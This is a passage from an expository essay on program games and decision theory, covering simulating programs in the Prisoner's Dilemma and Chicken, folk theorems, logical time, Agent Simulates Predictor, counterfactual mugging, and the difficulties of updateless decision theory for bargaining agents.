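Suppose Ann and Ben both submit this program. Ann's program simulates Ben's, which simulates Ann's, and so on. Each program in the chain has a 5% chance of stopping, so the chain is 20 programs long on average. The last program cooperates, the one simulating it copies its move, and so on back to the start. Oesterheld compares the result to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. Here, each simulation replaces an earlier round.

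The other player would earn less by trying to exploit the 5% chance that the program cooperates outright. In the version of the Prisoner's Dilemma that Oesterheld describes to Filan, each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3. Against this program, always taking the dollar earns $1.15 on average, while always giving earns $3. Taking would pay better only if the program cooperated outright more than two thirds of the time. So two copies of the program form an equilibrium, as Oesterheld (2022) notes in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*.

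A version for Chicken would Swerve outright 5% of the time and otherwise copy the other driver. Always Daring against it gives an average of −8.3, while always Swerving gives 3. (A rival could still gain by Daring very rarely, but only by about 0.0002.)

A program can simulate another without analyzing how it works, so this method could work on neural networks. With three players, however, each program has to simulate two others. If each simulation has a 5% chance of stopping, it starts 1.9 new ones on average, so the process may never end.

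Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers. The position of the first number below 0.05 determines how many layers of simulation a program may run. The program removes at least the first entry before passing the list to the programs it simulates, so they have fewer layers left. This guarantees that the simulations end, but the programs need a shared source of randomness.

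### What transparency leaves open

Program games make many outcomes possible besides cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Tennenholtz proved that any payoffs the players could produce can occur in equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least its "minimax" payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to. With two players, this is also the most a player can guarantee itself. Game theorists call this kind of result a folk theorem.

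Tennenholtz's proof extends the idea of comparing code. Every player submits the same program, which lists a target strategy for each player and the harshest punishment for anyone who deviates. If all the program texts match, each player follows its target strategy. If one player submits something else, the others punish that player, which then gets no more than its minimax payoff.

The theorem allows very lopsided deals. Oesterheld sums it up to Filan by saying that "almost everything can happen". In the game where each player either takes $1 or gives the other $3, Ann might always give while Ben gives only 60% of the time. She then gets $1.80 on average and he gets $3.40. Ann has no reason to submit a different program, because Ben's program would then always take the dollar, leaving her with at most $1.

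In Chicken, each driver's minimax payoff is 1. Swerving guarantees at least that, and the other driver can prevent anything more by Daring. Suppose that Ben's target strategy is to Swerve and Ann's is to Dare with probability x. The payoffs are then

3 + 2x for Ann and 3 − 2x for Ben.

Every x from 0 to 1 gives an equilibrium, and so does the same arrangement with the roles reversed. The drivers can therefore split their total of 6 in any way that gives each at least 1.

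The possible program equilibria include both drivers Swerving, which was not an equilibrium of the original game, but they also include some terrible outcomes. In one of these, both drivers Dare about 41% of the time, crash in about one game out of six, and each get an average payoff of 1.

The theorem does not specify which equilibrium Ann and Ben should aim for. Suppose Ann submits a matching program that would give her 4 and Ben 2, while Ben submits one that would give them 3 each. The texts differ, so each program punishes the other, which in Chicken means playing Dare. They crash, although either deal would have been better for both.

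More flexible programs can clash as well. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives an example in which two AI assistants scheduling a meeting each hold out for their own principal's favourite slot. The same can happen in Chicken. Suppose Ann expects Ben to submit this program: "If the other program always Dares, Swerve. Otherwise, Dare." This would be a sensible choice, because it exploits drivers who give way and avoids crashing into those who never do. Ann's best reply is a program that always Dares. If Ben also expects Ann to submit the conditional program, he makes the same reply, and they crash.

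Both made the best choice given what they expected, but they expected the wrong thing. Their programs could read each other, but Ann and Ben had to choose them without knowing what the other would submit. The bargaining problem has moved from the choice of action to the choice of program. (DiGiovanni and colleagues propose programs that can renegotiate, which would limit the damage.)

### When computation has a cost

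The folk theorem assumes that computation time does not affect payoffs. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) lets players submit any program, including ones that might run forever, but multiplies each player's payoff by δᵗ, where t is the number of steps their program takes and δ is slightly less than 1. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a player whose program runs for a trillion steps loses about 63% of their payoff. A player whose program never finishes gets a payoff of zero.

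Most of the folk theorem still holds. If each player could get more than its minimax payoff, and payoffs shrink slowly enough as the programs run, the players can get arbitrarily close to any payoffs that give each at least its minimax. Fortnow calculates the minimax using only punishments that don't involve randomising. The equilibrium program checks whether the other program has the expected form. If it doesn't, the equilibrium program simulates it and then chooses the action that most hurts the other program's owner.

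The programs can also toss a fair coin together without communicating. Each player includes a string of random bits in its program, and both programs combine the two strings in the same way. As long as one player's bits are random, the other can't bias the result. Ann and Ben could use this to decide who Dares and who Swerves, which would give each of them 3 on average.

Fortnow's theorem requires payoffs of at least zero, since otherwise players could shrink their losses by computing longer. We can meet this condition in Chicken by adding 9 to every payoff. Each driver's minimax payoff is then 10, which corresponds to 1 in the original game, so nearly the same range of deals remains available.

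But penalizing computation time does eliminate some equilibria. In one of Fortnow's games, Ann always gets 1 from playing Up and can never get more. When she plays Up, Ben gets 5 from Left and 4 from Right. When she plays Down, he gets 1 either way. Without the penalty, there could be an equilibrium in which Ben always plays Right and Ann plays Up two thirds of the time. Ben would average 3, and he wouldn't switch to Left because Ann's program would respond by playing Down, leaving him with 1.

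When delay lowers payoffs, Ann has no reason to read Ben's program, because she can't gain from reading it and gets her payoff of 1 soonest by playing Up immediately. Ben can then safely play Left. Only players who stand to gain from an agreement will spend time checking that the other side is keeping to it.

Reducing payoffs for running time can also create equilibria. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the higher number wins $100, with a tie splitting the money. This game ordinarily has no equilibrium, because a player can always name a higher number. In Fortnow's model, both players can submit a program that names 1 if the other program has the expected form, and otherwise simulates the other program and names a number one higher than its output. Both programs then name 1, and the players split the money, minus a tiny deduction for running time. Neither player gains by switching,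 because any other program loses or runs forever.

In this model, quick decisions save computation. That is a separate matter from any strategic advantage in deciding before the other player does.

### How well could AI systems know each other?

Some AI systems could play something close to a literal program game. Oesterheld gave Filan the example of a charity that uses an AI system to decide how much to give to other charities, and publishes the code. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the programs could also be prompts, which people write and language models carry out. Critch and colleagues point out that human institutions already allow something similar, since one company can read another's bylaws.

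Often, though, a player would rather not be transparent. A trading firm doesn't want its competitors to know how its software trades. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes a country that could avoid a war by letting a rival's inspectors confirm that its army is strong. The inspectors would also discover the army's weak point, which the rival could then attack, so the country refuses and the war goes ahead. DiGiovanni and Clifton propose a device that discloses the information only if the rival's device commits the rival to the agreed deal. They considered this degree of transparency and commitment out of reach for systems that existed at the time.

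Sharing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how a neural network behaves, would solve only part of the problem. Ann could check that Ben's model is the same as hers, and she could run it. But a language model's behavior also depends on its instructions and on what it has already read, so she would need those as well. She would also need some assurance that Ben will use the model he showed her.

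More often, agents will have only partial information about each other. They might know that they run on the same family of models, or be able to test each other with questions. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability distribution over which program it might be facing, instead of the other program's text.

Partial information about each other's programs provably doesn't help if players can deviate without detection. Suppose Ann could replace any program she submits with one that looks the same to Ben's program but takes whatever action she likes, and Ben could do the same. Then the pure equilibria of the program game produce exactly the same outcomes as those of the original game. In Chicken, exactly one driver swerves in each pure equilibrium, so the players can't sustain a deal in which both swerve.

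Testing an agent beforehand can run into this problem. If Ben knows only how Ann's program behaves on his tests, then for all he knows the program could do anything in other situations. He can learn from the tests how it will behave in the real game only if it can't distinguish the tests from the game.

Duclaux and colleagues also ran experiments with eight simple programs playing the Prisoner's Dilemma. They varied transparency, meaning how much each program learned about which of the eight it was facing, from 0% (nothing) to 100% (the opponent's exact identity). They also varied how sure a program had to be that its opponent was one it would cooperate with. When programs needed to be 80% sure, every equilibrium was mutual defection at 47% transparency. At 48%, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it. When programs needed to be only 50% sure, the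 threshold was 14% or lower, depending on the kind of information they received. When they needed to be certain, only full transparency led to cooperation.

These exact thresholds probably depend on the choice of programs. The Prisoner's Dilemma also has an obvious outcome to aim for, which Chicken lacks. Still, the thresholds suggest that agents may not need to know each other very well to cooperate.

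A rough calculation for Chicken supports the same conclusion. Suppose Ann and Ben have settled on both Swerving, and each submits a program that Swerves unless it detects that the other will Dare. If Ben secretly submits a program that always Dares, he gets 5 when Ann's program fails to detect this and −9 when it succeeds. If honest programs never misjudge each other, Ben gains by cheating only if Ann's program catches his less than one time in seven. False alarms also do little harm if they are rare and independent. If each program wrongly Dares against an honest one 10% of the time, two honest programs crash once in a hundred games and still average 2.88.

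## Who moves first when the order is set by reasoning

When Ann throws out her steering wheel and Ben then Swerves, Ann moves first because she acts earlier. When agents never communicate, the order depends on whose reasoning depends on whose. Writers on acausal bargaining call this ordering logical time. Ben may choose years before Ann does and still be the one who adapts, if he worked out what she would do and picked his reply to it.

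### Logical time

A chess player considers moving her bishop, plays out the rest of the game in her head and loses, so she leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game is never played on a board, but it comes before her real move in logical time because that move depends on how the imagined game ends.

A prediction can come after the decision it predicts in logical time, even though it is made first. In a puzzle called Parfit's Hitchhiker, a driver finds you stranded in the desert and will take you to town only if he expects you to pay him on arrival. He decides hours before you pay or refuse, but his decision comes after yours in logical time because he is responding to what he thinks you will decide. He can predict this because he is good at reading faces and people's faces tend to match their conduct, a regularity that comes earlier than either decision.

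An agent that predicts another is trying to come later than the reasoning it predicts, so two agents that predict each other compete to be later. In Chicken, though, the later agent does worse. If Ann has worked out that Ben will Dare, she Swerves and gets 1, less than her average payoff in the mixed equilibrium.

Standard game theory avoids the question of order. In a Nash equilibrium, it is as if each player had moved after the other. Nobody has defined logical time precisely, so it's unclear whether it can contain a loop like that. In one rough model, a machine proves every theorem, starting with the shortest proofs, and each fact is dated by when the machine proves it. But a machine with stronger axioms may find a much shorter proof of the same fact. So if one agent searches longer and the other has stronger axioms, each can be later than the other in one respect.

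Logical time also makes a single game look like a repeated one. An agent can study smaller versions of its game, including the same game between players who have had less time to think, and treat these as earlier rounds. It could then play tit for tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma that happens only once. However, the folk theorem applies to repeated games, so almost any outcome is still possible. Repetition also gives players a reason to teach each other, since a driver who always Dares in the imagined rounds may train the other to Swerve in the real one. All this assumes that both players imagine the same rounds, which they may have no reason to do.

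### The 2009 exchange

The question of order came up in August 2009, in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* (2009), which sketches a forerunner of functional decision theory. Wei Dai, who helped develop updateless decision theory, responded with a game in which a causal decision theorist does better than an agent who follows Yudkowsky's theory.

In Dai's game, a powerful being called Omega has two AI systems that follow the theory, and you submit a third. Omega's systems read your system's code. Two of the three then play a Prisoner's Dilemma without knowing which opponent they face. Each gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 6 and the other gets 0.

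If your system also follows the theory, all the systems cooperate and yours gets 5. If you instead submit a causal decision theorist, it will defect. Each of Omega's systems then has an even chance of meeting yours or its twin, which will make the same choice it does. Each can expect 2.5 from cooperating and 1 from defecting, so it cooperates, and your system gets 6.

Yudkowsky replied that Omega's systems might defect whenever they see a causal decision theorist, to discourage people from submitting one. Your system would then get only 1. The result depends on whether Omega's systems adapt to your submission or you adapt to their policy. He called the question of who acts first an open problem.

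Dai suggested that who can simulate whom determines the order. If Ann can simulate Ben but he can't simulate her, Ben moves first. He can treat her decision as depending on his, while she has to take his as given. Yudkowsky answered that moving second always seemed to be a disadvantage, since it lets an opponent in Chicken throw out the steering wheel every time and get away with it, and he asked for counterexamples.

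### When moving second helps

Moving second is sometimes better. The simplest example is rock-paper-scissors, where a player who knows the other's move can always win. Similarly, an army that knows the enemy's plan while hiding its own has an advantage. A buyer and a seller who are both unsure of the fair price may each want the other to name a figure first.

| Game | Agent who moves first | Agent who adapts |
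|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 5 | 1 |
| Splitting $10, in whole dollars | $9 | $1 |
| Choosing a side on a wide road | passes safely | passes safely |
| Rock-paper-scissors | loses | wins |

An agent gains from being predictable when the predictor's best reply is good for the agent. In Chicken, if Ann predicts that Ben will Dare, her best reply is to Swerve, which is what Ben wants. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to any move is the one that beats it, so being predictable hurts a player. Bargaining over a division is usually more like Chicken, because someone who foresees a firm demand does best by taking what is left.

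Yudkowsky tried to fit rock-paper-scissors into his view as well, suggesting that a player could move first by fixing a conditional strategy, such as "rock if you play scissors", and then simulating the opponent. The reply was that a stronger opponent could base its move on a googolplex of digits of pi, which Yudkowsky could not compute. He accepted that the player with more computing power might win a game of pure conflict if neither player has private random numbers.

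He then asked what would happen between programs with equal power, each limited to 100 million steps and able to read the other's code. One answer was that each program should scramble a number repeatedly until it has nearly run out of steps, then use the result to pick a move. The scrambling has no known shortcut, so neither program has enough steps to finish both its own calculation and the other's.

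### Stupid winners

Dai noticed that if the weaker agent moves first in a game like Chicken, where moving first is an advantage, it could win just because it can't think hard enough to model its opponent. Dai called this the problem of "stupid winners", but wondered whether asking for an explanation of it was like a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem asking why the stupid one-boxers keep winning.

Yudkowsky did not accept that such agents would win. He argued that an agent with more power or knowledge can always follow the strategy it would have followed with less, so a rational agent should never regret having more. If it does, it would want to rewrite itself, which suggests that something is wrong with its decision theory.

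Dai doubted that a strong agent could always hold back. If its opponents reason as it does, they may hold back too, and a weaker opponent that can't simulate the strong agent may not trust it. Yudkowsky thought computing power was irrelevant because the essential reasoning on simple problems takes very little of it, and an agent too weak to do that reasoning can't work out how its opponent would respond. A strong agent also doesn't have to give in to whatever a weaker one has fixed in advance.

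His most interesting argument concerns a piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it. The cardboard moves first because it doesn't depend on anyone's reasoning, but it can't adapt, and usually somebody has to choose to play it. If Ben sends cardboard marked "Dare" because he expects Ann to Swerve, his choice depends on a prediction about her, so it's no longer clear that he moved first. Ann might be an agent who Dares against cardboard that somebody wrote to exploit her.

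This seems right about agents who choose to be simple, but some agents may be simple by accident. Another commenter in the 2009 thread imagined a population of cooperators in which a random mutation produces one causal decision theorist, who looks like everyone else, defects against his neighbours and does very well. Because the mutation was random, no incentive could have deterred it. Yudkowsky granted that such a population might go on cooperating if cardboard were rare enough, though he denied that its occasional wins would make the cardboard rational. In Chicken, if Ann knows that she faces cardboard marked "Dare" and that nobody wrote it to exploit her, the most she can get is 1.

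Yudkowsky also thought that because both players want to move first, probably neither will. He guessed that they might randomise, as in games where players move at the same time, but he had not developed the idea. He admitted that his theory did not fully account for logical order. His principle that power should not hurt is a plausible test for a decision theory, but it doesn't show which theory would pass.

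### Agent Simulates Predictor

In April 2010, Drescher distilled the problem into a puzzle called Agent Simulates Predictor. (He credits Dai and others with earlier versions based on the Prisoner's Dilemma.) It is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who has far less computing power than the agent. She can't simulate the agent, but she can reason about it in general terms. The agent can simulate her. Things then go badly for the agent:

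1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether she put $1,000,000 in the closed box.
2. Whatever it learns, the contents now look like a settled fact, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The agent takes both.
3. The predictor doesn't need a simulation to see this coming, so she leaves the closed box empty.
4. The agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent that couldn't compute the prediction could have taken one box and received $1,000,000. The stronger agent lost because it acted on the result of its simulation. Its extra power would have done no harm if it had ignored that result.

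The same thing can happen in bargaining. *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a game, devised by Vladimir Slepnev, between a human and an agent that can fully simulate the human. Each writes down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player is paid the number they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. A human who knows about the agent's ability should write 9, because the agent will foresee this and its best reply is 1.

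Slepnev also built a formal model of Drescher's puzzle. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* (2015), by the pseudonymous writer orthonormal, compares it with a similar case in which the agent does well. In both cases, the agent and the predictor search for proofs, one using the axioms of ordinary arithmetic and the other using the stronger axioms of set theory, which can prove that arithmetic is sound.

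The agent first looks for a proof that one of its actions would pay $1,001,000. If it finds none, it tries $1,000,000, then $1,000, then $0, and it takes the first action for which it finds a proof. The predictor tries to prove what the agent will do, and fills the closed box if she proves that it will take only that box.

In the case that goes well, the agent uses set theory but can only search for proofs up to a certain length. The predictor uses arithmetic and has no limit. The agent can't retrace the predictor's whole search, but it knows that arithmetic is sound and that the predictor has time to find the answer. It can therefore prove that the closed box is full if and only if it takes one box. This rules out a proof that either action pays $1,001,000. The agent then proves that taking one box pays $1,000,000, so it takes one box. The predictor proves that the agent will do this, and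 fills the box.

With the proof systems and limits swapped, the predictor uses set theory with a limited search, and the agent uses arithmetic with no limit, so it can follow her search to the end. If the closed box is full, the agent proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, and takes both. If the closed box is empty, the best it can prove is that taking both pays $1,000, so it again takes both. The predictor quickly proves that the agent takes both boxes either way, so she leaves the closed box empty.

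In the second case, the agent can search longer but the predictor has stronger axioms, so each is later than the other in one respect. It is also debatable whether the agent makes a mistake. The agent can't prove in arithmetic that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so it has no guarantee that her predictions are reliable. It is still worrying that the agent can prove that taking one box would pay nothing but can't prove that it would pay $1,000,000, so from its own point of view the million was never available.

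### Is the problem fair?

A decision theory shouldn't lose credit for doing badly in a game that punishes everyone except people who choose the first option in alphabetical order. Defenders of functional decision theory say that Newcomb's problem is different, because the predictor responds only to what the agent decides, not how. Chris Leong's *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* (2018) accepts this for Newcomb's problem, but not for Drescher's problem. A weak predictor can only predict agents whose reasoning is simple enough, so if two agents both take one box, she might fill that box only for the agent whose reasoning she can follow.

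One reply is to imagine a long series of these problems, in which every predictor knows what happened in the earlier ones. A predictor who learns from them will come to expect that an agent that always takes one box will do so again, whatever its code looks like. Then only the agent's policy matters, which seems fair.

This can't rescue every version of the problem. At the extreme, the "predictor" is a single line of code that leaves the box empty, with a note saying that it does so because it knows the agent will take both boxes. No agent should give up $1,000 for that. Drescher faced the milder complaint that his predictor might as well be a rock, since her prediction doesn't depend on the agent's decision. He agreed that it doesn't under the notion of dependence that updateless decision theory then used, but he questioned whether that was the right notion for making decisions.

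The complaint about fairness has less force in bargaining, because Ben isn't trying to set a fair test of Ann's decision theory. If he can tell that she will compute his move and adapt to it, he has a reason to Dare, even though a less capable driver would have done better in her place.

### Why bluffing fails

Ann might hope to get the benefits of moving first without committing. Suppose she can still react at the last moment. She announces that she will Dare, but privately plans to Swerve if Ben Dares. If he believes her, he Swerves and she gets 5. If he doesn't, she Swerves and gets 1, which is no worse than if she had said nothing.

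This is a good plan against someone who only hears the announcement, but if Ben models Ann's reasoning, he sees that she will privately plan to give way if he keeps going, so he Dares. She can't hide this with a cleverer plan, because he follows that reasoning too. She benefits only from a position she will actually hold. She also doesn't need to prove that she is serious by throwing the steering wheel out of the window if Ben can already tell that she won't turn it.

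The hitchhiker has the same difficulty. Once the driver has caught him in a lie, repeating the promise won't help, because he is still the person who lied a moment ago. He has to show that something in his reasoning has changed and that it won't change back during the ride, when he will have plenty of time to think.

Bluffing works less well the better the model is. If Ben sees through the bluff with probability d, Ann's expected payoff from bluffing is 5(1 − d) + d, or 5 − 4d. This is 3 at even odds, which is better than the mixed equilibrium, and falls to 1 when d is 1.

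### Refusing to look

Schelling's point about unreachable bargainers suggests that Ann can defend herself by putting on a blindfold where Ben can see. If both drivers wear blindfolds, neither has any reason to throw out a steering wheel. In acausal bargaining this defence seems even easier, because Ann can decline to simulate Ben.

Even if Ann refuses to model Ben, he can still model her and predict that she will act on what she already believed about him. If she thought he would Dare with a probability below 1/6, she Dares. He foresees this and Swerves, and she gets 5. If she thought the probability was higher, she Swerves, he Dares, and she gets 1. Refusing to model Ben is therefore a kind of commitment, and whether it helps her depends on what she believed about him when she made it.

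A more cautious driver might add a laser scanner that beeps if Ben's car hasn't swerved. She could then avoid a crash without learning whether Ben has a steering wheel. But if Ben knows about the scanner, he can safely Dare, because she will give way whenever he doesn't. She would do better against him with the blindfold alone, but only if he could tell that she had no scanner.

Agents who will never meet can avoid a fight by refusing to model each other, because neither then has any reason to act because of the other, but they also give up any gains from trade. The two drivers can't opt out this way because they are already on the same road. If both refuse to model each other, and each thinks there is less than a one in six chance that the other will Dare, they both Dare and get −9.

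## Choosing a policy before learning more

Ann can avoid adapting to Ben by refusing to model him, but an updateless agent doesn't have to stay ignorant. It uses its starting beliefs, called its "prior", to choose a policy for everything it might learn, and then sticks to that policy.

### Counterfactual mugging

The standard example is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. Omega, who is honest and predicts people very well, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks Ann for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether she would have paid on heads, and gives her $1,000 if so. (Vladimir Nesov's original version, in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), has a prize of $10,000 and swaps heads and tails.)

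Say the coin lands heads. Paying now costs Ann $100 and gains her nothing, so if she updates on the coin, she refuses. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

½ × (−$100) + ½ × $1,000 = $450,

while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. If Ann is updateless, she pays. Omega doesn't need to be a perfect predictor for this to be the better policy. With these amounts, it only has to be right more than 55% of the time.

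Keeping a secret is a more realistic problem with the same structure as Omega's. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game, played here by Ann and Ben. Ann draws a card, which is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Ben. He then states a probability p that it is high. Ann loses p² dollars, and Ben does best by stating what he believes.

If Ann draws a low card and shows it, Ben says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Ben will know that any card she hides is high, and each high card will cost her $1. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Ben always says ½ and she always loses 25 cents. So before looking at her card, she would want to commit to hiding it, even though she would prefer to show a low card once she saw it.

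People disagree about whether Ann should pay Omega. One argument for paying uses a symmetric version, in which Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands and gives her $1,000 if she would have paid had it landed the other way. Paying then always leaves her $900 better off than refusing. Abram Demski's *Two Types of Updatelessness* (2018) separates "all-upside" cases like this one from "mixed-upside" cases like the original mugging, where one possible Ann loses so that another can gain. The symmetric version is good evidence that updating can be a mistake, but it doesn't show that Ann should pay when only an Ann who never existed would gain.

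William MacAskill devised a case that makes updatelessness look much worse. In one version, Ann must take one of two boxes. If she takes the right-hand box, she will have a few hours of cleaning to do. She can see that the left-hand box contains a bomb that will kill her if she takes that box. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because he expected her to take the right-hand box, and he was wrong only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Beforehand, the best policy was to take the left-hand box, because the predictor would almost certainly have foreseen this and left it empty. An updateless agent therefore takes the left-hand box despite seeing the bomb, a choice Schwarz calls "insane".

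### Many commitments at once

Whether an agent is updateless is a separate question from whether it follows causal, evidential or functional decision theory. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* gives each of the three theories an updateless and an "updateful" version. An updateless causal decision theorist takes one box in Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to her policy, but she still defects in the twin prisoner's dilemma.

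Suppose an agent updates on everything it learns but can rewrite its own code. If it expects Omega to toss a coin tomorrow, it should rewrite itself today so that it will pay. It has similar reasons to prepare for the card game and for Chicken. It can't list every such case in advance, but it can adopt a general rule of doing whatever it would have committed to if it had thought about the situation beforehand. *The Commitment Races problem* describes this as making many commitments at once, and argues that responsive agents have strong incentives to do it as soon as possible.

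Arbital's online entry *Updateless decision theories* credits the idea of updatelessness to Wei Dai and Nesov. It notes that updateless agents also refuse bad offers in the ultimatum game and resist simple blackmail.

But an agent that adopts the rule also binds itself in situations it has never thought about. When Kokotajlo first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless, and he was later glad that a human can't really make such a commitment.

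Some philosophers favour a different kind of consistency, which they call "sophisticated" choice. A sophisticated agent foresees that it won't pay Omega and plans accordingly, so it never breaks its own plans. Given the chance, though, it would still rewrite itself before the toss. An updateless agent seems to have no such reason to change, since it already does what its earlier self would have wanted. Demski notes in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) that this is only a conjecture. ("UDT" stands for updateless decision theory.)

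### From a coin to a digit of pi

Omega could use a mathematical fact instead of a coin. Suppose that neither Ann nor Omega has worked out whether the trillionth digit of pi is even or odd, and that Omega had no say in which digit they use. If the digit is even, Omega asks Ann for $100. If it is odd, she gets $1,000, provided she would have paid had it been even. She thinks the two are equally likely, so a policy of paying is again worth $450. If she would still pay after computing that the digit is even, she is updateless about logic as well as about what she observes.

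Paying is harder to accept here than with a coin, which could have landed the other way. An even digit could never have been odd, so Ann would be giving up $100 to benefit an impossible version of herself. Yet this kind of updatelessness matters most in acausal bargaining, because if Ann works out what Ben's program will do, she has learned a mathematical fact. The agent in Agent Simulates Predictor also loses by acting on the result of a computation.

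Updatelessness about logic is also much harder to achieve, as Scott Garrabrant explains in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017). In the usual models of updatelessness, an agent knows all of mathematics from the start and learns only from observation. Because its reasoning will never improve, it can choose an action for every possible observation at the start and later follow that list without further thought.

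Real agents learn mathematics as they go. An agent's first self can't specify an action for every theorem a later self might prove, because it isn't clever enough to consider them all. It has to choose a complicated program for its later selves to run, without fully understanding what the program will do. Garrabrant compares this to people trying to direct an AI system more powerful than they are. The people start out in control because they design the system, but they may not keep control.

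Ann may also have no sensible prior to go back to. Garrabrant's *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) looks at logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. It works like a market, where traders bet on statements and the prices serve as probabilities. Prices become more reliable the longer the market runs, but the early ones may be nonsense. An updateless agent needs a prior that reflects a considered view of everything it might later prove, and the early prices don't provide one.

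### Can an agent learn without losing its advantage?

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on updatelessness about logic, argued in 2024 that a better design won't remove the difficulty. Learning the trillionth digit of pi might help an agent in many ways, some of which it can't foresee. But if the agent lets the digit affect whether it pays Omega, it gives up the policy worth $450. Soto thinks every piece of information involves this trade-off between the benefits of using it and the strategic benefits of not using it.

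In Chicken, the information is what Ben will do. If Ann uses it, she can avoid a crash, but Ben can exploit her, as he could when she had the laser scanner. She can face this problem even without simulating him in detail, because thinking about his incentives for a while might convince her that he will Dare.

If Ann knew exactly when each fact would be useful, she could get both benefits. For example, she could plan to compute the digit only if a quiz host asks for it, and then forget it. But she doesn't know what situations she will face, so she can't list all the exceptions in advance.

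Soto argues that if Ann learns everything and then decides which facts to use, she only moves the problem to that later decision. Suppose she has learned that Ben will Dare. If she decides whether to use this fact based on everything she knows, she sees that using it gets her 1 and ignoring it gets her −9. She will use it, and Ben can predict that she will. If she instead decides without relying on what she has learned, she is being updateless.

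Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to remain ignorant, because it will respond to whatever it learns as its past self would have wanted. In the card game, Ann can look at her card as long as she hides it whatever it is. Yudkowsky agreed that somebody could punish an agent just for knowing something, but thought that the punisher would lose by doing so.

Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn, but answered that the trade-off is about which facts an agent should let affect its actions. An updateless agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors may choose policies that clash.

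Agents with matching priors can clash as well. Suppose Ann initially thinks there is a 10% chance that Ben will Dare whatever she does, and a 90% chance that he will predict her policy and respond to it. Always Daring is then worth 3.6 to her, by the same calculation as for throwing out the steering wheel, while giving way whenever he Dares is worth 1. If Ben has the same beliefs about her, he also chooses to always Dare. Even if they then learn all about each other before they crash, neither will turn, because neither policy depends on what they learn.

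Ann could instead treat Ben like the cardboard marked "Dare", and Swerve only if he is stubborn for reasons unconnected with her. If she can tell this from strategic stubbornness, the policy is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 = 4.6 by her prior. But if Ben adopts the same policy, each sees that the other's stubbornness is strategic, so neither swerves and they crash again.

A commenter on Demski's *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) defended a policy like this one, arguing that it can deter clever drivers from making themselves stubborn. The reply was that the updateless driver would have to prove that the other will Dare and still not treat this as settled. This requires updatelessness about logic, which nobody knows how to achieve in general.

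Yudkowsky's reply seems to refute the idea that updateless agents should be afraid of information, but it doesn't show that two of them will choose compatible policies. Even superintelligent agents might not manage it, because, as Soto points out, some tasks don't get easier with ability. A player who improves at Go will find it easier to beat a given human, but no easier to beat a copy of herself. Similarly, cleverer agents can find better ways both to cooperate and to take a little more than their share.

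### The race to know less

In *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection*, Demski describes an updateless agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. The agent also wants to know how everyone else will respond to each policy it could choose, but it has to find this out without letting the answers influence it in ways it hasn't already approved. Demski describes a meeting between two such agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

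The agents have less time to think and a more complicated choice to make. In Chicken, Ann has only two actions. If her action can depend on Ben's, she has four policies. If Ben's action can depend on which of the four she chooses, he has 16, and if hers can depend on which of those he chooses, she has 65,536. Each agent also wants to choose early and simply, so that the other can predict its choice and adapt to it.

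Updatelessness works well within a single agent because the Ann who sees heads and the Ann who sees tails share a prior. Demski compares this to moral theories that ask people to choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", as if they didn't know who they would turn out to be. If Ann and Ben each ignore what they have learned, there is no reason their remaining beliefs should match, and they can't check whether they do without using the information they are supposed to ignore.

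### How much should an agent trust its prior?

A bad prior can cause trouble even for an agent with no rivals. Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* describes a case in which Omega returns every week and asks for another payment because of the same coin toss. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because its prior gives the toss the same odds every week. If Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, the agent pays forever for the sake of an outcome that is mathematically impossible.

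In Demski's other example, Lizard World, an agent starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that it will end up among lizards who richly reward agents for being updateful. It finds itself on Earth, where there are no such lizards, but it still refuses to pay Omega because its policy has to suit both worlds and the lizards would have rewarded it more than Omega would.

This example is silly, but an agent needs to take a wide range of possible worlds seriously if it is to learn which one it is in. Some of those worlds may contain something like the lizards. So when people say that updateless agents pay Omega, they are assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior gets in the way. (Demski's preferred response, open-minded updatelessness, lets an agent revise its prior in some ways.)

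### Thinking briefly before choosing a policy

*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017), also by Demski, proposes a compromise in which the agent thinks briefly and uses the resulting beliefs to choose a policy. It then thinks for much longer, and the policy determines how it uses what it finds. In the formal version, a logical inductor runs for f(n) steps, where f(n) is much smaller than n, and the agent uses the inductor's beliefs at that point to pick a program. The program then turns the inductor's beliefs after n steps into an action.

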